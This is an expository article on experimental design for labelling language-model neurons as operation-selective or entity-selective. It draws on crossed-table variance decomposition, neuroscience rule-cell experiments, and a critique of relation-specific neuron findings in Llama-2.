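# Stimulus designs that separate operation selectivity from entity selectivity in language-model neurons

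## What it means for a neuron to track an operation or an entity

A large language model predicts which token (a word or part of a word) is likely to come next in a text. It has a few dozen layers, each with thousands of units called neurons, and every neuron has a numerical value, its activation, at every token. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside such models, try to work out what these values depend on. They often run the model on a set of prompts and see which ones activate a given neuron.

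A neuron that is strongly active on the prompt "The capital of France is" may respond to requests for a capital regardless of the country, to France regardless of the question, or only to the two together. One prompt can't distinguish these possibilities, and neither can many larger sets of prompts, including some that look reasonable. The label a neuron gets can therefore depend as much on the experimenter's choice of prompts as on the neuron.

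### Neurons, activations and output vectors

Current language models are transformers. A transformer carries a vector for each token, called the residual stream, through its layers. Each layer adds to this vector through attention, which moves information between tokens, and through a feed-forward block, or MLP (multilayer perceptron), which works on one token at a time. The MLP projects the vector onto a larger set of hidden units, passes their values through a nonlinear function, and projects the result back down. A neuron is one of these hidden units, and its activation is its value after the nonlinear function and before the projection back down.

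The block's output is then a sum over neurons, in the form that appears in *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025):

output(x) = a₁(x)·v₁ + a₂(x)·v₂ + … + b

Here aᵢ(x) is the activation of neuron i on input x, vᵢ is that neuron's output vector, and b is a constant. Training fixes the output vectors, so only the activations change from prompt to prompt. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020) describes the sum as a memory in which a neuron's input weights are a key that matches some pattern in the text, its output vector is the stored value, and its activation is the coefficient on that value.

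A neuron's output vector can add something to the residual stream other than what activates the neuron. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, mention the possibility of a neuron that detects Ireland and adds a direction for Dublin. Selectivity, the degree to which an activation changes with one factor and not with others, concerns only the input side, so such a neuron could be selective for an entity and still contribute to the answer.

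Researchers disagree about whether single neurons are worth labelling. Many believe that models spread concepts over many neurons, and they prefer to train a sparse autoencoder, a second network that re-expresses the activations as a larger set of "features". *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) disputes this view with evidence from prompts in which the verb must agree with its subject. In Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, about 200 neurons accounted for nearly all of the model's preference for the right verb form, which was about as compact as the best result with features. Circuits built from the coordinates of the MLP's output were some 100 times larger. Arora, Wu and colleagues suggest that this is because the nonlinearity acts on each hidden value separately, which distinguishes individual neurons from the coordinates of the output.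 In a second task, in which the model must go from a city to its state and then to that state's capital, they found small sets of neurons for single steps such as city to state.

That makes the neuron a defensible unit, although linking a small set of neurons to a step is a weaker result than linking one neuron to one step. Using neurons as the unit also means that findings about features, attention outputs or whole residual-stream states need a separate test before they can be applied to neurons.

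### The table of prompts

The operation is what the prompt asks the model to do or retrieve: "capital of", "add", "translate into French". The entity is the item to which the operation applies, such as France, Barack Obama or the number 68. With two operations and two entities there are four prompts:

| | France | Japan |
|---|---|---|
| **capital** | The capital of France is | The capital of Japan is |
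| **currency** | The currency of France is | The currency of Japan is |

This is a crossed design because it pairs every operation with every entity. Two prompts in the same column differ only in the operation, which makes them a minimal pair for the operation, and two in the same row are a minimal pair for the entity. In a nested design, each operation has its own entities. Nesting arises naturally because we ask for the capitals of countries and the spouses of people, but the operation and the kind of entity then vary together, so each confounds the other.

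Write a(o, e) for the activation of one neuron on the prompt with operation o and entity e, read at one agreed token, for now the last. For a crossed table one can always write

a(o, e) = m + α(o) + β(e) + γ(o, e)

The first term, m, is the mean over all the cells. The two main effects are the operation effect α(o), which is the mean of row o minus m, and the entity effect β(e), which is the mean of column e minus m. The interaction γ(o, e) is what remains of the cell's activation after subtracting the other three terms, and it is specific to that pairing of operation and entity. The four terms add up exactly to the recorded activation.

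The terms also divide up the variance. By construction the operation effects sum to zero over the rows, the entity effects sum to zero over the columns, and the interaction sums to zero along each row and down each column. If one subtracts m, squares both sides and averages over the table, every cross term therefore drops out. For α(o)·γ(o, e), for instance, one can average over the entities first, and the interaction in row o averages to nothing. What is left is

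variance of a = mean of α² + mean of β² + mean of γ²

Dividing each part by the total gives three shares that sum to 1. Statisticians call this decomposition the functional analysis of variance. In *Causal and Interpretable Structures in LLM Compositional Tasks*, Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) prove the corresponding result for three factors and apply it to prompts in which three months vary independently. They decompose whole residual-stream states, so the squared length of a vector replaces the squared activation.

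The proof needs a complete table with equal weight on every cell. *Multilingual Emotion Neurons in Large Audio-Language Models* (Zhao, Koehn and colleagues, 2026) fits the two-factor version to single MLP neurons in four models that take speech as input, two of which have empty cells in their tables. The factors are the speaker's language and the emotion. The paper picks out emotion-selective neurons in two ways, from the fitted emotion effect and from data pooled over languages. In the two models with complete tables, the two selections are almost identical, with an overlap of 0.98 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. In the two models with empty cells, the overlap is 0.41 and 0.63.

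### Three neurons on four prompts

Suppose three neurons, P, Q and R, have these activations:

| Prompt | P | Q | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| capital of France | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| capital of Japan | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| currency of France | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| currency of Japan | 1 | 1 | 1 |

P and Q are easy. P has a mean of 2.5, an operation effect of +1.5 for capital and −1.5 for currency, and nothing else, so the operation takes the whole of its variance. Q is the same with entities in place of operations. R has a mean of 1.75, and its capital row averages 2.5 against 1 for the currency row, which makes the operation effect ±0.75. The columns give the same figures. The interaction is then what it takes to get back to the recorded values:

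| Prompt | Mean | Operation | Entity | Interaction | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| capital of France | 1.75 | +0.75 | +0.75 | +0.75 | 4 |
| capital of Japan | 1.75 | +0.75 | −0.75 | −0.75 | 1 |
| currency of France | 1.75 | −0.75 | +0.75 | −0.75 | 1 |
| currency of Japan | 1.75 | −0.75 | −0.75 | +0.75 | 1 |

Every effect has the same size, 0.75, and each contributes 0.5625 to a total variance of 1.6875. R's variance splits into three equal parts.

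If an experimenter keeps France and changes only the operation, R's activation falls from 4 to 1, exactly as P's does, and R looks tuned to the operation. Another experimenter who keeps "capital of" and changes only the country also sees a fall from 4 to 1, exactly as with Q, and concludes that R is tuned to the entity. A third who starts from the currency of Japan and changes either element sees 1 both times and may well discard R as unresponsive. All three measurements are correct, but each covers only part of the table, and detecting the interaction requires all four cells.

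Nesting is a more serious problem. Suppose the experiment contains only the capital of France and the currency of Japan. P, Q and R all give 4 and 1. The difference of 3 is the operation's part plus the entity's part, which is 3 + 0 for P, 0 + 3 for Q and 1.5 + 1.5 for R. The interaction has the same value in both cells, so it cancels. Repeating the two prompts, however many times, would not separate the operation's part from the entity's part. The other diagonal is no better for testing a single neuron. On the capital of Japan and the currency of France, Q gives 1 and 4, so it looks like a neuron that responds to currency.

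When each operation is paired with a different group of entities, the difference between two row averages contains both the operation effect and the difference between the two groups' average entity effects. Adding entities to each group shrinks the second difference if the experimenter assigned entities to operations at random, but not if one operation always comes with countries and the other always with people.

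R's variance splits equally partly because the table is small. In a table of ten operations by ten entities, a neuron that responds to only one cell has about 9% of its variance in each main effect and 82% in the interaction. R might also equally well respond to the answer rather than the pairing, since only one of the four prompts leads to "Paris". Separating these possibilities requires a table in which different pairings share an answer, as they do in arithmetic.

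### Why interactions are to be expected

One might hope that neurons like R are rare. The way neurons compute gives little reason to think so.

The simplest nonlinearity, the ReLU, leaves positive values alone and replaces negative ones with 0. Let the input to a neuron be a plain sum: 2 if the prompt asks for a capital, 2 if it mentions France, and a constant of −3. For the capital of France that makes 2 + 2 − 3 = 1. For the capital of Japan or the currency of France it makes 2 − 3 = −1, which the ReLU cuts to 0. The input was additive and the output is a conjunction, with the same proportions as R. How much interaction appears depends on the constant alone:

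| Constant | capital, France | capital, Japan | currency, France | currency, Japan | Interaction share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0% |
| −1 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 5% |
| −3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 33% |

So a neuron with this additive input is free of interaction only if no prompt in the table pushes its input below the threshold. The same neuron may show an interaction when tested with other countries or questions.

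Most recent open models use gated neurons, which multiply. In the SwiGLU variant, which Llama, Mistral and Qwen models share, the activation is

a(x) = Swish(w_gate · x) × (w_in · x)

where x is the normalised residual-stream vector, w_gate and w_in are two sets of input weights, and Swish is a smooth relative of the ReLU. The neuron thus takes two readings of the same vector. Suppose the first factor depends only on the operation, g(o), and the second only on the entity, h(e). The activation is g(o)·h(e), and a little algebra gives the interaction as

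γ(o, e) = (g(o) − mean of g) × (h(e) − mean of h)

The interaction vanishes only if g or h is constant across the table. If g is 2 for capital and 0.5 for currency, and h is 2 for France and 0.5 for Japan, their products give activations of 4, 1, 1 and 0.25, and the interaction accounts for about 15% of the variance.

The second reading can also be negative, and then the main effects can mislead. Suppose g is 2 for capital and 0 for currency, and h is +2 for France and −2 for Japan. The activations are 4 and −4 in the capital row and 0 and 0 in the currency row. Both rows average zero, so there is no operation effect, even though the neuron is active only when the prompt asks for a capital. Half the variance comes from the entity effect and half from the interaction. Gerstner and Schütze stress that strong negative activations, which make the neuron subtract its output vector, are a normal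 part of how gated neurons work. A missing main effect is therefore weak evidence that a neuron doesn't respond to a factor.

It is less clear how often the two readings concern different things. Gerstner and Schütze compared the weight vectors of neurons in 12 models and found that the gate and linear weights of most neurons are close to perpendicular. That would fit a neuron that combines an operation with an entity, but they also describe neurons that use two perpendicular readings to check for the same concept, which they call double checking. In OLMo-7B, another open model, one neuron promotes the word "well" when both of its readings indicate that "well" is already a likely continuation. Perpendicular vectors can each partly align with the same direction. For example, (1, 0) and (0, 1) are perpendicular, and each has a cosine of about 0.7 with (1, 1). Weights alone therefore can't sort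 neurons into P, Q and R. Gerstner and Schütze's examples of double checking are a handful of neurons from the last layers, picked because they looked interpretable, so they don't show how common it is.

There is some direct evidence that interactions are large in practice. Zhao and colleagues took the 0.5% of neurons most selective for emotion and measured how much of their emotion response was the same in every language. After a correction for noise, which otherwise inflates the interaction, the constant part was 30% to 59% of the total, depending on the model. The rest was interaction between language and emotion. (The total excludes the main effect of language.) This evidence has three limitations. Emotion in a speech clip is a property of the input, not an operation in the sense used here. They recorded the output of the gate, before multiplication by the second reading. And each language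 came from a single collection of recordings, so differences between languages also include differences in speakers, microphones, and whether the speech was acted or natural. They report that the interaction followed recording style at least as closely as it followed kinship between languages. Still, in two of the four models, less than half of the emotion response was the same across languages, even though the neurons were selected for a clear preference among emotions.

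### Responding to a factor and being used for it

The discussion so far covers only what a neuron's activation correlates with. Determining whether the model uses that activation requires an intervention.

In ablation, the experimenter runs the model on a prompt, replaces a neuron's activation with zero or with its mean over some set of prompts, and checks what the model can no longer do. In activation patching, the replacement comes from another prompt. For example, the experimenter records the neuron's activation on a prompt about the capital of Japan, runs the model on a prompt about the capital of France, substitutes the recorded value, and lets the rest of the computation continue. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) formally defines this step the same way, with everything before the chosen component running as normal and the component then taking the substituted value.

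The replacement value matters a good deal. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) points out that zero has no special meaning for a neuron. P never drops below 1 on the four prompts, so setting it to 0 puts the model in a state that none of them produces. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) raises the same objection to zero ablation in general. A neuron with an activation of 4 on every prompt in the table would respond to neither factor, but zeroing it could still ruin the model's answers.

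Mean ablation stays closer to the model's normal operation, but it can miss a neuron's effect. According to *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024), it removes only the information that varies across the prompts used to compute the mean. If those prompts are all questions about capitals, P's mean is 4, so ablation replaces 4 with 4 and changes nothing, however much the model depends on P. If the mean is taken over the full table, it is 2.5, and ablation changes P's value.

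Patching has a corresponding limit. If the two prompts are about the capitals of France and Japan, patching changes Q and R from 4 to 1 and leaves P unchanged. *How to use and interpret activation patching* gives a similar example, in which swapping Angela Merkel for Joe Biden exposes components that distinguish the two people but misses those that register "political leader". The results of causal tests therefore also depend on the choice of prompts, although such tests are sometimes treated as a cure for badly chosen ones.

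A good intervention can clearly distinguish factors a model uses from those it merely responds to. The prompts of Arora, Liu and colleagues state that a conference runs between, for example, January 13 and March 13, and that this is the same time as between May 13 and a date the model must complete. Call the three months A, B and C. To get July, the model needs the gap between A and B, but not the gap between B and C or between C and A. Yet in the middle layers of Llama-3.1-8B, the interactions for all three pairs were clearly structured by the gap between the two months. The researchers then subtracted one interaction at a time from the state at the last token. The unmodified model had the right month among its three best guesses on 85% of the prompts. Accuracy dropped steeply around layers 15 to 17 when they subtracted the A–B interaction, but hardly changed when they subtracted either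 of the others. Their control experiments suggest that this kind of structure can arise merely because two months occur in the same prompt. The experiments used whole layer states, but a neuron's orderly response to a factor can also be a by-product.

A weak ablation effect is also hard to interpret because later layers may recompute what the experimenter removed. Arora, Liu and colleagues therefore also measured how far the model recovers when only the mean of the state is left at one layer. Another possibility is that the model lacks the ability that ablation is meant to remove. When Zhao and colleagues switched off emotion-selective neurons, the damage was greatest for anger, happiness and sadness and smaller for fear and neutral speech, although responses to the latter two were more constant across languages. They attribute this to how well the models performed before ablation. One model,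 MiniCPM-o-4.5, recognised fear in fewer than 1% of the clips, so no ablation could make it much worse. It got neutral speech right 99% of the time, largely because "neutral" was its default answer, and switching off the neurons selective for neutral speech could not change that default.

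## How neuroscientists separated rules from the pictures and numbers they apply to

Neuroscientists had already faced the same problem in animals. They can use a fine electrode to record how often a single brain cell fires, and this firing rate is analogous to a neuron's activation in a language model. To study rules, they train an animal to switch between two rules and look for cells that fire more under one than the other. But a cue has to tell the animal which rule applies, and a cell that fires more under one rule may only be responding to its cue.

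### Two cues for each rule

Wallis, Anderson and Miller (2001), in *Single neurons in prefrontal cortex encode abstract rules*, dealt with this by giving each rule two signals. Two monkeys saw a picture and, after a short delay, a second picture. Under the match rule they had to release a lever if the pictures were identical, and under the nonmatch rule if they were different. A cue lasting a tenth of a second came with the first picture and indicated the rule:

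| Kind of cue | Match | Nonmatch |
|---|---|---|
| Juice (both monkeys) | a drop of juice | no juice |
| Background colour (monkey A) | blue | green |
| Tone (monkey B) | low | high |

Here the rule is the operation, the picture is the entity, and the cue is a surface form of the operation. A cell that responds to the taste of juice distinguishes the two cues in the first row but should not distinguish blue from green. A cell that tracks the rule should fire more for the same rule in both rows, and equally for the two cues that mean "match".

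The experiment crossed rule, kind of cue and picture, and used four new pictures every day. The monkeys got 70% of trials right on their first encounter with a new picture, so they hadn't just memorised what to do with each one. The analysis used only firing from before the second picture appeared, when a monkey couldn't yet know whether it would have to release the lever. Preparation for the movement therefore can't explain the difference in firing between the two rules. Difficulty is also unlikely to explain it, since error rates under the two rules differed by 0.1% and reaction times by 7 milliseconds.

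The researchers recorded 492 cells in the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, without selecting them for responsiveness. They called a cell rule-selective if it had a main effect of rule and no interaction with the kind of cue or the picture. One such cell fired 24.8 times a second under the match rule during the delay and 13.2 times under the nonmatch rule, whatever the cue or picture. The shares below are for cells that passed in at least one of two periods, the showing of the first picture or the delay after it, and a cell can count in more than one row:

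| Selective for | Share of 492 cells |
|---|---|
| Rule | 41% |
| Cue × rule interaction | 34% |
| Kind of cue | 27% |
| Picture | 14% |
| Rule × picture interaction | 2% |

The extra cues made it possible to identify the cells in the second row, which fired most for a single cue, such as the drop of juice. They respond like neuron R in the earlier example, with the kind of cue in place of the entity. If the experiment had used only juice cues, a cell that responded to the drop of juice would have fired more under the match rule for every picture and been mistaken for a rule cell. Wallis and colleagues acknowledge that some of these cells may carry information about the rule only when it is cued through one particular sense, but the data can't distinguish this from a response to the cue itself.

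They also applied a stricter test. Four cues can form two pairs in three ways: by rule, by kind of cue, or by neither. A cell counted as grouping the cues in one of these ways only if its firing differed significantly in all four comparisons between the pairs and in neither of the two comparisons within them. Ninety-one cells met this standard. Of these, 69 grouped the cues by rule, 15 by kind of cue and 6 by neither. The last grouping is a useful control, because there is no obvious reason to expect a cell to respond alike to juice and green. The 69 cells are 14% of all those recorded, much less than 41%. Even this test treats two responses as the same if they don't differ significantly, so it could miss a small preference for one of two equivalent cues.

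The experiment included both of the rules the monkeys knew but only four of the countless pictures they could have seen, so it would usually have missed a cell that responds to only a few particular objects. The table therefore doesn't show that rule cells are three times as common as picture cells. The low rate of rule × picture interaction is also easier to interpret for rules than for pictures. Two tests at the 1% level would produce interactions in about 2% of cells by chance, so the rule cells apparently kept their preference across the day's four pictures.

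### Addition and subtraction in two notations

*Neuronal codes for arithmetic rule processing in the human brain* (Kutter, Boström and colleagues, 2022) used a similar design with operations closer to those in prompts. Nine people with epilepsy, who had electrodes in the medial temporal lobe for clinical reasons, did simple addition and subtraction while the researchers recorded 585 cells. Each trial showed a number from 1 to 5, an operator, and then a number from 0 to 5, with a 0.8-second pause after each. The operator was either a sign ("+" or "–") or a German word ("und" for add, "weniger" for subtract). The numbers appeared as digits in half of the trials and as groups of dots in the other half.

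The same brain region also contains cells that respond to numbers. Kutter, Bostroem and colleagues (2018), in *Single Neurons in the Human Brain Encode Numbers*, found separate groups of these cells for digits and for dots, so surface form is a problem for entities too. To distinguish operation-selective cells from number-selective ones, the 2022 experiment paired every first number with both operations, in both notations. A cell counted as exclusively rule-selective if its firing showed a main effect of operation and no main effect of notation, the first number's value, or digits versus dots.

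It also helped that participants saw the operator before the second number, so for an interval they knew the operation but not the second number or the answer. Answers had to lie between 0 and 9, which limited the second number. For example, subtracting 5 was possible only if the first number was 5. Once the second number appeared, the operation was therefore partly confounded with that number and with the answer. The exclusively rule-selective cells were found in the interval before the second number, and their share fell to chance once it appeared.

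| Region | Cells | Exclusively rule-selective, operator on screen | Exclusively rule-selective, pause after it | Decoding across notations (addition / subtraction) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parahippocampal cortex | 126 | 7% | 5% | 57% / 64% |
| Hippocampus | 199 | 4% | 5% | 73% / 69% |
| Entorhinal cortex | 107 | not above chance | 7% | worked in one direction only |
| Amygdala | 153 | not above chance | 5% | at chance |

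The counts are small, with 20 cells while the operator was on screen and 31 during the pause. Chance alone would produce about six at the 1% level, so some of the individual labels are probably wrong.

The definition also has a gap, because it covers only main effects. A cell might fire at 4 for "+", 1 for "–" and 2.5 for either word. Addition would then average 3.25 and subtraction 1.75, while signs and words would both average 2.5. The cell would qualify because it has an operation effect and no notation effect, even though it doesn't distinguish the two operations when they appear as words. Wallis and colleagues' requirement of no interaction would exclude it.

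Kutter and colleagues tested for this in whole groups of cells. They trained a classifier to tell addition from subtraction on the word trials and tested it on the sign trials, then did the reverse. Guessing would be right half the time. Accuracy averaged over both directions, shown in the last column of the table, was highest in the hippocampus. The classifier failed in the amygdala, even though eight cells there were exclusively rule-selective. The amygdala may have had too few informative cells, but another result suggests that activity there depended on the notation. When the researchers trained a classifier on both notations together, its performance in the amygdala came mainly from one cue, the word "weniger".

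The hippocampus and the parahippocampal cortex also differed in how stable their coding was over time. In the hippocampus, a classifier trained at one moment after the operator still worked later in the trial. In the parahippocampal cortex, it worked only around the moment of training, because cells there quickly changed what they responded to. An operation label for one of those cells therefore applies only at a particular time in the trial.

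Cueing an operation in a second notation removes only the confounds that come from the notation. *Recruitment of the premotor cortex during arithmetic operations by the monkey* (2024) describes cells related to addition and subtraction in a brain area involved in planning movement. The experiment preferentially linked addition with the right hand and subtraction with the left, and many of the cells later represented the movement. If an operation reliably leads to one kind of response, changing how it is cued won't separate the two.

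### Cells that respond to combinations

Both designs pick out cells with a clean preference and set aside the others, which may also do something useful. Fusi, Miller and Rigotti (2016) point out that training a monkey on one demanding task engages about 40% of randomly sampled prefrontal cells. If each cell served only one function, two or three tasks would use up all the cells. Many cells in fact behave differently in different contexts, a property Fusi and colleagues call mixed selectivity. *Categorical encoding of decision variables in orbitofrontal cortex* (2019) calls the mixing nonlinear when the two factors interact, as they do in neuron R.

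Rigotti, Barak, Warden and colleagues (2013), in *The importance of mixed selectivity in complex cognitive tasks*, argued that nonlinear mixing expands what the rest of the brain can compute. The lever task shows why. Suppose one cell has activity 1 under the match rule and 0 under nonmatch, and another has activity 1 if the pictures are the same and 0 if they differ. A downstream cell adds the two with weights u and v, and the monkey releases the lever if the total exceeds some threshold:

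| | Same pictures | Different pictures |
|---|---|---|
| **Match rule** | u + v (release) | u (hold) |
| **Nonmatch rule** | v (hold) | 0 (release) |

The two "release" totals and the two "hold" totals have the same sum, u + v, so no choice of weights can put both "release" totals above the threshold and both "hold" totals below it. Adding more cells that respond only to the rule or only to sameness doesn't help. A cell that is active only when the rule is match and the pictures are the same makes the separation possible. With a weight of 2 for this cell and −1 for each of the others, the totals are 0 for both "release" cases and −1 for both "hold" cases, and a threshold of −0.5 separates them.

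When cells respond to more varied combinations, a downstream cell can make more of these distinctions by simply adding up their responses. Researchers call such activity high-dimensional. Rigotti and colleagues examined recordings from monkeys that had to remember sequences of objects. The researchers could read each aspect of the task from the population's activity even after removing individual cells' selectivity for that aspect. The dimensionality dropped on trials where the monkeys made mistakes, which suggests that responses to combinations matter for behaviour, although a lapse of attention could cause both the drop and the mistake.

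The main reply is that random mixing may belong to an early stage of learning. In *Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex*, Wójcik, Stroud and colleagues (2026) recorded 376 prefrontal cells in two monkeys, starting with the first session of a new task. A blue square or green diamond led to a reward, but a blue diamond or green square did not, so only the combination of colour and shape predicted the reward. At first, the cells' preferences for colour, shape and their interaction were distributed much as a random model predicts. By the last of four learning stages, most of the structured selectivity was for the interaction, and the population carried less information about colour and shape separately.

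These late cells still respond to a combination, but whether they count as mixed depends on the factors in the table. They show an interaction between colour and shape, but they would look pure if the experimenter had labelled the trials "rewarded" and "unrewarded". Their activity might also reflect expectation of reward or preparation for a movement, so the researchers ran a second experiment.

In that experiment, two new colours signalled the same mappings as blue and green, so each mapping from shape to reward now had two colour cues. The researchers could apply this two-cues-per-rule design before the shape appeared, when the monkey couldn't yet predict the reward. Early on, a cell's preference between the two mappings under the old colours didn't correlate significantly with its preference under the new ones (−0.15). After learning, the correlation was 0.37. The researchers moved the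 electrodes between sessions, so the two correlations come from different samples of cells.

Wallis and colleagues recorded from monkeys that were already proficient, so learning could explain why so many of the monkeys' cells passed. Wójcik and colleagues suggest that differences in training may also explain the disagreement with earlier work, in which animals often learned a task in parts. They acknowledge that mixing may persist when an animal must perform several conflicting tasks. By that reasoning, a language model should show a good deal of mixing because it handles a very large number of operations, but evidence from monkeys can't show whether it does.

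Human memory cells show less mixing. *Lack of context modulation in human single neuron responses* (2025) reports recordings from patients who followed two different stories about the same person or place. Of the cells that initially responded to the person or place, 97% did not change their response with the story while the patients were learning it. Fewer than 1% of the initially unresponsive cells responded to a particular person or place in a particular story. A story is a setting, not an operation. However, Bausch, Niediek and colleagues (2026) used a picture-comparison task with changing contexts and reached a compatible conclusion in *Distinct neuronal populations in the human brain combine content and context*. They concluded that separate groups of cells work together to link an item to its context. These recordings do not include a causal test. The University of Bonn (2026) describes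 disrupting the interaction between the cells as an important next step.

### At least two surface forms for each operation

For language models, every operation should have at least two surface forms. Suppose a neuron responds to the word "capital". If every prompt has the form "The capital of France is", the neuron will show a perfect operation effect across a hundred countries, and testing a hundred more won't reveal the mistake. A second wording without that word, such as "The government of France sits in the city of", can reveal it. "The capital city of France is" is a poor choice because it keeps "capital". Juice and background colour worked well as cues because they had so little in common.

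Each form should occur with every operation and every entity, as signs and words did for addition and subtraction. Some experiments on language models also give arithmetic in several prompt formats. If only one operation gets a second wording, wording and operation are again partly confounded. The operation effect should appear in each form separately, with little interaction between operation and form. An average over forms isn't enough, because the imaginary cell that distinguished "+" from "–" but not the two words would still show an operation effect on average. Two forms per operation are the minimum, because any property that both forms share, such as the kind of answer they call for, still varies with the operation.

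## Relation neurons found with different entities for each relation

A fact can be written as a subject, a relation and an object, such as NVIDIA, chief executive and Jensen Huang. The subject is an entity, and the relation is an operation. In *On Relation-Specific Neurons in Large Language Models*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) looked for neurons that respond to a relation regardless of the subject. They used the 7-billion- and 13-billion-parameter versions (7B and 13B) of Llama-2, an open model that Meta released in 2023. Each relation had its own subjects, so the design is nested. The evidence is stronger than the nested design alone would suggest, partly because half of the relations concern people, but it leaves several other explanations open.

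### Scoring 835,584 units

The facts come from the dataset of *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models* (2023). Liu and colleagues kept the 12 relations with more than 300 facts each:

| Kind of subject | Relations |
|---|---|
| People | father, mother, occupation, instrument, sport, playing position |
| Companies | chief executive, headquarters |
| Landmarks | country, continent |
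| Products | maker |
| Stars | constellation |

For each relation, they set aside 50 facts for testing and made prompts from the rest, such as "The CEO of NVIDIA is? Answer:". The prompts that the model answered correctly were the positive examples. The negative examples were four times as many prompts, drawn at random from the other 11 relations.

The researchers then averaged each unit's values over all the tokens in a prompt, including those of the subject's name, and scored the unit by how well this average picked out the positive examples. To compute the score, called average precision, they sorted the prompts from the highest average to the lowest, found the fraction of prompts that were positive up to and including each positive example, and averaged these fractions. For example, if two of ten prompts are positive and they rank first and fourth, the fractions are 1/1 and 2/4, and the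 score is 0.75. A perfect unit scores 1, and a unit that responds at random scores about 0.2 in this experiment, because a fifth of the prompts are positive. The 3,000 units with the highest scores became the relation's "relation-specific neurons".

The ranking treated both of the values that a gated neuron multiplies together, and every coordinate of the MLP's output, as separate units, so many of these units are not neurons in the sense of hidden units. This gives 835,584 candidates in the 7B model, which has 352,256 hidden units. Setting either of a neuron's two values to zero silences the neuron, because their product becomes zero. Setting an output coordinate to zero instead removes a mixture of contributions from every neuron in the layer.

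Liu and colleagues also tested the two types of reading separately. Selecting only gate readings gave results similar to the full selection, but ablating units selected by the other reading had little effect on most relations. Since zeroing either reading silences the same neuron, the difference must come from which neurons the two rankings pick. The second reading may be a poor guide because it can be strongly negative when a neuron is active, while the score treats only high values as a sign of the relation. A neuron that consistently subtracts its output vector when the prompt asks for a father could therefore rank at the bottom for "father".

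The selected units were mostly in the middle layers, except those for "mother" in the 13B model. The researchers suggest that by the middle layers the model has combined enough information from the words to work out the relation.

### Switching the units off

To test whether the model uses these units, the researchers set all 3,000 to zero and asked about the 50 held-out facts, counting an answer as correct if its first two tokens were right. Accuracy dropped notably for most relations in both models, but hardly changed when they zeroed 3,000 randomly chosen units instead, averaged over ten draws. The ranking therefore finds units that matter for these questions, even though the 3,000 are only 0.36% of the candidates in the 7B model.

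The number of neurons that had to be zeroed to reduce accuracy varied widely across relations. In the 7B model, zeroing only 50 neurons cut accuracy on constellations from 80% to 50%, and accuracy on instruments fell similarly. Accuracy on occupations was still about 20% after 50,000 neurons were zeroed. With 3,000 neurons zeroed, accuracy reached zero in only one case, the relation between a landmark and its country in the 13B model.

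The researchers describe three properties of the units. The first is cumulativity: zeroing more of them destroys more facts. They checked this on the 103 held-out facts, across all relations, that the 7B model still got right without the top 1,000 units but got wrong without the top 3,000. When they zeroed only the additional 2,000, the model failed on just 25 of these facts. For the other 78, it could manage without either group but not without both. Playing position was the main exception, with 11 of 20 facts lost. The revised version of the paper puts the point as a matter of joint contribution, in which Liu and colleagues say that no single neuron fully encodes a fact on its own. (They also suggest that facts which are common in the training data survive ablation better.)

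Versatility means that relations share units. The researchers measured the effect of one relation's units on another by the relative drop in accuracy,

drop = (original accuracy − accuracy after ablation) / original accuracy

In both models, zeroing the units for "sport" considerably reduced accuracy on playing positions, but the reverse was not true. Zeroing the units for "constellation" reduced accuracy on continents, perhaps because both relations involve location.

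The last property, interference, is that ablating the units for one relation can improve answers about others. In the 7B model, accuracy on mothers rose when the researchers zeroed the units for any of five other relations. These gains are weaker evidence than the drops. Some of the small ones may be noise, because a model that gets 20 of 50 test facts right needs only one more correct answer to improve by 5%. The pattern of effects between relations also differed considerably between the two models.

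### New subjects of the same kind

Liu and colleagues conclude that the units are "entity-irrelevant". They reason that the held-out facts have no subjects in common with the facts used for selection, so an accuracy drop on the held-out facts must come from the relation the two sets share.

This rules out the explanation that the top units for "chief executive" respond only to NVIDIA, Panasonic and the other companies in the selection set, since removing such units should not affect questions about new companies. But besides the relation, both sets of questions are about companies, use the same wording and often have the same answers.

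The kind of subject is a more serious problem for some relations than for others. Consider a unit that responds equally to every prompt about a certain kind of subject and to nothing else. If all 12 relations contribute equally to the pool of prompts, its score follows from the number of relations that share that kind:

| Unit responds to | Relations with that kind of subject | Score for each of them |
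|---|---|---|
| Stars | 1 | 1.00 |
| Products | 1 | 1.00 |
| Companies | 2 | 0.73 |
| Landmarks | 2 | 0.73 |
| People | 6 | 0.36 |

For "chief executive", for example, there are four negative examples for each positive one, and one eleventh of the negatives are about company headquarters. The fraction of company prompts that are positive is therefore 1 / (1 + 4/11), or 0.73. A star detector would get a perfect score for "constellation" even if its activation did not depend on the question.

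Ablation doesn't solve this problem, because a model that can't recognise a star will probably also fail to name its constellation. Liu and colleagues' own results support this. They applied their method to 11 "concepts", or kinds of subject, using prompts such as "Lincoln has a", whose completion depends on who Lincoln is. Zeroing the top 3,000 units for stars greatly reduced accuracy on questions about stars. Units selected for the entity can therefore cause the same kind of damage as units selected for the operation.

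In the same experiment, most units were on a relation list or a concept list but not both. In the 13B model, the units for "person" had little overlap with those for relations such as "mother", and zeroing the "person" units barely changed accuracy on questions about people. So a general response to people probably doesn't explain the relation units for people in that model. The overlap was more widespread in the 7B model.

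The neurons for "company" clearly overlapped with those for "chief executive", as did those for "landmark" with those for "continent". The researchers think "person" behaves differently because it is a more general concept. Another reason is the design, in which a person detector scores only 0.36 for any one relation, while a company or landmark detector scores 0.73. The people also differ between relations, with athletes in the sports questions and musicians in the instrument questions, so a neuron for athletes could rank highly for "sport" without responding to people in general.

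Relations that share a kind of subject further support Liu and colleagues. Zeroing the units for "chief executive" slightly improved accuracy on headquarters in both models. If those units mainly recognised companies, accuracy should have fallen, so the lack of a drop counts against that explanation even if the small improvement wasn't real. The results for landmarks are less clear. Zeroing the units for "country" improved the 7B model's accuracy on continents but reduced the 13B model's.

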